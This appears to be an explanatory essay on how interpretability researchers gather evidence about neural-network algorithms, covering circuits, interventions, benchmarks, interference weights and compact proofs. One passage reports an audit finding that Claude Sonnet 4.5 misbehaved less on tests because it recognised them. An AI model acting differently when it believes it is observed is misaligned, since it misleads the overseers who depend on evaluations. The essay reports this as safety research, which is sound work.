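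Several circuits can each match a network's output on every prompt. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating one component, by setting it to 0, leaves the output unchanged, so the circuit through A and the circuit through B both match the full network.

| Circuit | Correct output for every input? | Prediction for input 0 when A is forced to 1 |
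|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 1 |
| B alone | Yes | 0 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 |

All three circuits have a faithfulness of 1.0. Preferring the smallest doesn't pick out one circuit, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 makes the real network output 1, which rules out B alone. Forcing B to 1 likewise rules out A alone. Ordinary faithfulness scores don't include either of these experiments.

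Even the correct circuit does not describe the algorithm's steps. The whole network, taken as a circuit, always has a faithfulness of 1.0 because it leaves nothing out to ablate, but a list of all its components is not an algorithm. A smaller circuit has fewer components to interpret, but the researcher still has to work out what each one computes, and the score does not depend on the researcher's interpretation.

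## What evidence would support a claim about the algorithm?

Evidence that a network runs a particular algorithm has to come from tests whose results depend on that algorithm's steps. Flipping the stored bit s reverses the answer in all three same-or-different programs, so this result doesn't support one program over the others. But the programs compute s in different ways, and researchers can detect the differences by editing earlier values or by trying numbers above 2.

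### Telling the three programs apart

On the pair (0, 1), Program 2 stores the difference −1. Adding 1 makes it 0, so the program prints "same". Program 1 stores three products, all 0 for this pair. Setting one of them to 1 makes the dot product 1, so this program also prints "same". Program 3 stores the row number 2. Adding 1 gives row 3, which belongs to the pair (0, 2), so the program still prints "different".

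A researcher studying a real network doesn't know in advance what a stored number means, so a single "same" could come from a difference or from a product. Adding 1 on other pairs as well gives each program its own pattern:

| Pair | Program 1: one product | Program 2: a − b | Program 3: row number |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Same | Same | Different |
| (0, 2) | Same | Different | Different |
| (1, 0) | Same | Different | Same |

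The pattern identifies a program only among the candidates the researcher has thought of. A fourth program that stores b − a would give the same three answers as the table of rows. Adding 2 to the stored value for the pair (0, 2) distinguishes the two. The value of b − a goes from 2 to 4, so the fourth program still answers "different", while the table moves from row 3 to row 5, the row for (1, 1), and answers "same".

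The table of rows passed an earlier test for subtraction, in which the researcher translated each row into its difference and swapped in rows from other pairs. It fails here because the edit changes the number the program stores. The researcher could make the table pass by defining "add 1" as "jump to a row whose difference is 1 greater", but then the researcher would be doing the subtraction.

The pair (3, 3) separates the programs by their outputs alone. Program 2 subtracts, gets 0 and prints "same". Program 1 uses a one-hot code with three places, which has no place for a 3, so it codes each 3 as (0, 0, 0), gets a dot product of 0 and prints "different". Program 3 has no row for the pair and gives no answer. Any other general method of comparing numbers would also give "same", so that output rules out the table and the short codes, but the edits are still needed to establish subtraction.

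### Experiments that fit more than one account

An experiment that seems to test an algorithm's steps can still give the same result for a different algorithm. Stander and colleagues proposed that networks combine shuffles of five cards by tracking where single cards go. They tested this account with several edits to the networks, and all of the results agreed with it. Wu and colleagues, who later proposed a different account of these networks, made the same edits to networks that add modulo 53 and got the same results. Those networks can't be using the card-tracking algorithm, because it relies on smaller groups within the group of shuffles, and addition modulo 53 has no such smaller groups since 53 is prime.

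| Edit | Accuracy on shuffles | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the internal codes of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's code | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace each ReLU with an absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise centred on 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise centred on −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

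Each edit has an effect in the same direction in both kinds of network. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value had seemed especially strong evidence because it lowered the networks' average error, and Stander and colleagues saw no reason why it would if the networks were multiplying matrices, as the rival account holds. Wu and colleagues offer a more general explanation. A ReLU computes (x + |x|)/2, and in the circuits they found, the x/2 parts cancel when the next layer adds up the units. Using |x| instead therefore roughly doubles what remains, which makes an already accurate network more confident.

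They conclude that interventions like these can provide strong evidence against an explanation but only weaker evidence for it. The supporting evidence is weakest when nobody has worked out what a rival explanation would predict. If reversing one sign had left the accuracy unchanged, that would have been strong evidence against the card-tracking account, but the actual result gives little reason to prefer that account to a rival.

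### Practising where the answer is known

We can test how reliable a method is by trying it on a network whose algorithm is known. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the network carries out the program's steps by construction. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations a transformer can perform.

When the true circuit is known, a search method can also be given more straightforward scores than faithfulness, which Mueller and colleagues call a "fuzzy" metric. Suppose the true circuit has 10 connections and the method reports 12, of which 9 are correct. The method's *precision* is 9/12, or 75 per cent, and its *recall* is 9/10, or 90 per cent. Neither score depends on a choice of ablation. Mueller and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer to use a circuit chosen in advance to complete sentences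 with the right name, so that they could compute such scores for their benchmark.

*InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers with known circuits. Each was trained to respond to swaps the way a chosen algorithm would. Sharkey and colleagues list this kind of training, along with compiling, as a source of known explanations. ACDC, an automated search method, recovered the true circuits much better than an older method and about as well as a gradient-based one.

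Researchers "know" which algorithm such a network runs only because the network responds correctly to swaps, and an unrestricted mapping can produce the same evidence when the network runs a different algorithm. But the researchers fixed this mapping before training, so they couldn't have adjusted it afterwards to fit the network.

*InterpBench* describes its collection as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results in the best language models. Passing is less informative, because networks built around one small program may be much tidier than a language model. *Tracr* acknowledges that nobody is likely ever to compile a full language model. These benchmarks mostly score lists of components, so a method can do well without describing any step of the algorithm.

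Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, recover a program from a trained network. They first rewrite the transformer as an equivalent RASP program, then use interventions to find a small part of the program that is sufficient for the task. In small transformers that had learned to handle longer inputs than those in their training data, the result was often short and readable. This combines two kinds of evidence. The program comes from the network's own weights, and the success on longer inputs is evidence against a memorised table. The tasks were algorithmic puzzles and artificial languages, so it is unclear how much of a large language model would decompile into a short program.

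### What the weights can show

Deriving a network's behaviour from its weights can explain things that interventions leave unexplained. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), earlier accounts of modular addition never explained how the ReLU units produce the scores that the proposed algorithms require. Zhong and colleagues had described the units' combined effect by trying every input, but this only lists the function's outputs and gives no shorter description of it.

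In the weights, the units' offsets φ are spread around the circle, as in the networks He and colleagues studied, so adding up the units approximates an integral over φ. Wu and colleagues show that, for ReLU units, this integral has an exact solution proportional to the Pizza formula. The formula therefore follows from the arrangement of the weights, in addition to fitting the outputs well.

But single weights can also be misleading. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes a problem that arises when a network passes many connections through a short list of numbers. Suppose three inputs should each raise the score of one matching output, but everything has to pass through only two numbers. The best the network can do may be to represent the three inputs by directions 120 degrees apart. Each input then has a weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each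 of the others. The −0.5s have no role in the task and exist only because two numbers are too few to keep three inputs separate.

In August 2026, Anthropic researchers demonstrated this in a trained language model (Turner, Wu and Batson, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). The model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and its activations are 256 numbers long. Multiplying the matrices along each path gives a *virtual weight* for every pair of units, such as the direct effect of the token "IN" on the score of "E" as the next token. The model has about 331 million virtual weights.

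After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E". Yet the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths override this weight, and any effect it has makes the predictions worse. Someone who read only the weights might therefore wrongly infer a rule for completing words with "utions".

Turner and colleagues therefore measured two more properties of a weight. Its *effectiveness* is how much it changes the output probabilities on real text, and its *helpfulness* is how much removing it raises the average error. The "utions" weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", and its helpfulness is negative. Ranking by effectiveness moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which is a more common continuation.

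In another case, the weights suggest the wrong mechanism. One internal feature is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from the position in the text, which could suggest that it counts positions, but a second path through the attention heads supplies a position signal that almost exactly cancels the first. Attention to earlier code, such as "public" or ");", activates the feature, and direct negative weights keep it from responding to other white space. The researchers could see this only by running the model on text.

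Some large weights are very helpful, such as the largest weights of a feature for Chinese text, which point to the beginnings of Chinese characters. Removing the bad weights still leaves a complicated program. Deleting the least effective 70 per cent of virtual weights barely changes the model's predictions, but nearly half of the weights in a random sample had positive average helpfulness. That leaves tens of millions of weights to interpret in a very small model, although Turner and colleagues suspect that a better choice of units would reduce the number.

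### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

Running a network on every possible input proves how accurate it is without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this takes far too long for most networks. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using an explanation of the network to shorten the proof. The proof must assume that anything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as it could. A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

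Proving that Program 3 of the same-or-different programs is correct requires checking every row of its table, which means 9 rows for three numbers and 10,000 for a hundred. Program 2 needs a proof of only one line, because a − b is 0 exactly when a equals b. So does Program 1, because the dot product of two one-hot codes is 1 if their 1s are in the same place and 0 otherwise. Proof length therefore distinguishes the table from the two calculations, but not the calculations from each other. A compact proof establishes accuracy directly but supports a claim about the algorithm only indirectly, because the algorithm is the likely reason such a short proof exists.

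Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

A partial explanation makes it unnecessary to check all of the almost 17 million possible lists. Because of the way attention averages over positions, it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the list (9, 12, 40, 7), these include (9, 9, 40, 7) and (12, 12, 40, 7). If the network outputs 40 for every such simpler list, it must also output 40 for the original. Proofs that use the whole explanation are shorter.

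| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder worst cases | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two proofs differ in how they add up worst cases. Suppose one part of a network contributes y to the right answer's lead and another contributes −y, where y is either 0 or 10. The total is always 0, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 + (−10) = −10. If we know that the second part varies mainly with y, we can add it to the first part for each value of y and get the correct total. Using this kind of knowledge doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of arithmetic.

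Proofs of the same length also tended to give stronger guarantees for networks that the explanation fitted better, which were those whose attention depended almost entirely on the size of the numbers.

Compact proofs have also helped to compare rival explanations of the shuffling networks. Wu and colleagues used their explanation to build an idealised version of each network, whose symmetry let them check all 14,400 pairs of shuffles with a single run. They then calculated how far the real network's scores could be from the ideal ones. If the ideal network scores the right answer 5 points above any other, and the differences can reduce this lead by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 6, the pair counts as an error in the proof, even if the real network gets it right.

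This took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. Many of the networks without a useful guarantee differed from the explanation in ways nobody had noticed, such as lacking some of the units it requires. The card-tracking account gave no useful guarantee for any network, although many of its claims about single units are correct.

A successful proof is strong evidence that the explanation captures structure the network relies on, but a failed proof is weak evidence against the explanation because the proof's worst-case assumptions may have been too pessimistic. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend using compact proofs alongside interventions, which are better at refuting explanations than at confirming them.

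The main obstacle to proofs about larger networks is that worst-case errors grow from layer to layer. Suppose each layer can double the error it receives and add 0.1 of its own. The worst-case error is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two, 0.7 after three and 102.3 after ten. In a real network, many of these errors cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without an explanation of why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

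Researchers have also had to write each proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to construct one from a *crosscoder*, a second network that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. In a small model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for only about 30 per cent of the total feature input to a neuron. Penalising this overlap while training the crosscoder raised the share to 60 per cent and barely reduced how well the crosscoder rebuilt the activations. The method gives meaningful limits for a single MLP layer, but the accuracy it guarantees for a whole model is still no better than zero.

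### How much of this do researchers need?

Some researchers no longer aim for this kind of evidence because it is so hard to get. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that directly matter for making advanced AI safe. The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which give objective feedback on whether a method helps.

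The team cites its own work on sparse autoencoders as a reason. For much of 2024, it judged them by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features, and it learned little about whether they were useful. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers based on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that partial understanding has produced the useful results so far, though it doesn't call for an end to full reverse engineering.

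Its leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent because it had become better at recognising tests. When the auditors subtracted a direction for this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. A reliable effect was enough to bring out behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, so the auditors didn't need to know how Claude recognises a test.

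However, showing that the edit changes Claude's behaviour isn't enough to estimate how often Claude would misbehave outside tests. The estimate also assumes that the edit removed Claude's recognition that it was being tested and didn't cause misbehaviour in some other way. This assumption is about what the direction represents, so supporting it requires the controls that researchers use to check steering, but not a description of the full algorithm.

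One commenter on the post objects that the most important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replies that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a more specific criticism. It argues that methods that look inside a model are judged on the same measures as less resource-intensive methods that don't, so researchers keep the ones that score well, whether or not they produced any understanding. This is a risk if people measure only the proxy task. But the sparse autoencoders had the opposite problem, because their scores improved and researchers could not tell from those scores whether understanding had improved too.

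Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more hopeful about understanding whole networks. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata's paper, argues that researchers gave up on individual neurons because they misread early evidence. In a well-known example from an image model, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons for later layers to recombine. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, now says that no later neuron reads the combination. In a version of the model with a more modern design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

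Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is the positive or negative end of a neuron's range. This figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as a single job that grew, but someone else might count it as several.

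Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy comparison. A harder test was to use the description to write new text, some of which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Success on such inputs is good evidence that a description does more than summarise the examples it was based on.

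If these results hold up, they will make it much easier to find an algorithm's variables. A description of when a neuron is active doesn't explain how the network combines it with others, although Tigges and colleagues trace some of these connections too. Connections can also be unclear even when the units they link are clear. For example, the misleading weight from "IN" to "utions" directly connects two tokens, with no neuron involved.

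*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) tries to say what the extra understanding consists of. It distinguishes *behavioural faithfulness*, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the network, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where its intermediate values also match the network's at each layer. Explaining Program 3 as subtraction is behaviourally faithful because it gets every answer right, but it isn't explanatorily faithful, because it predicts a stored difference where the program stores a row number. Deciding whether intermediate values match still requires a mapping, so this definition doesn't solve the problem of choosing one.

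They also connect understanding with compression, since a good explanation uses regularities to convey more in less space. Compression alone isn't enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists accuracy, simplicity and precision among the virtues of an explanation, and points out that looking for compact proofs favours all three. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that the whole enterprise depends on a conjecture they call *explanatory optimism*, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. Successes in small networks support the conjecture for those networks, but don't show that it holds for large language models.

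How much evidence someone needs depends largely on whether they can test the intended use directly:

| Use | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Suppress a behaviour on familiar kinds of input | A reliable effect and a check for side effects |
| Bring out hidden misbehaviour in an audit | A reliable effect |
| Estimate behaviour outside the audit | Evidence of what the edit changes |
| Predict answers to new kinds of question | The relevant steps of the algorithm |
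| Show that two networks solve a task in the same way | The algorithm of each, at a stated level of detail, or a test that compares them |
| Guarantee performance on inputs nobody has tried | An explanation detailed enough for a proof |

Someone who holds s at 0 can confirm the effect by running the program. Before relying on the program for numbers it has never received, they would want to know whether it subtracts or looks up a row. If they can test those numbers first, they may not need to know this. Knowing the algorithm matters most when the new cases are too numerous, too rare or too dangerous to test. So far, researchers have turned explanations into guarantees only for very small networks trained on a single task.
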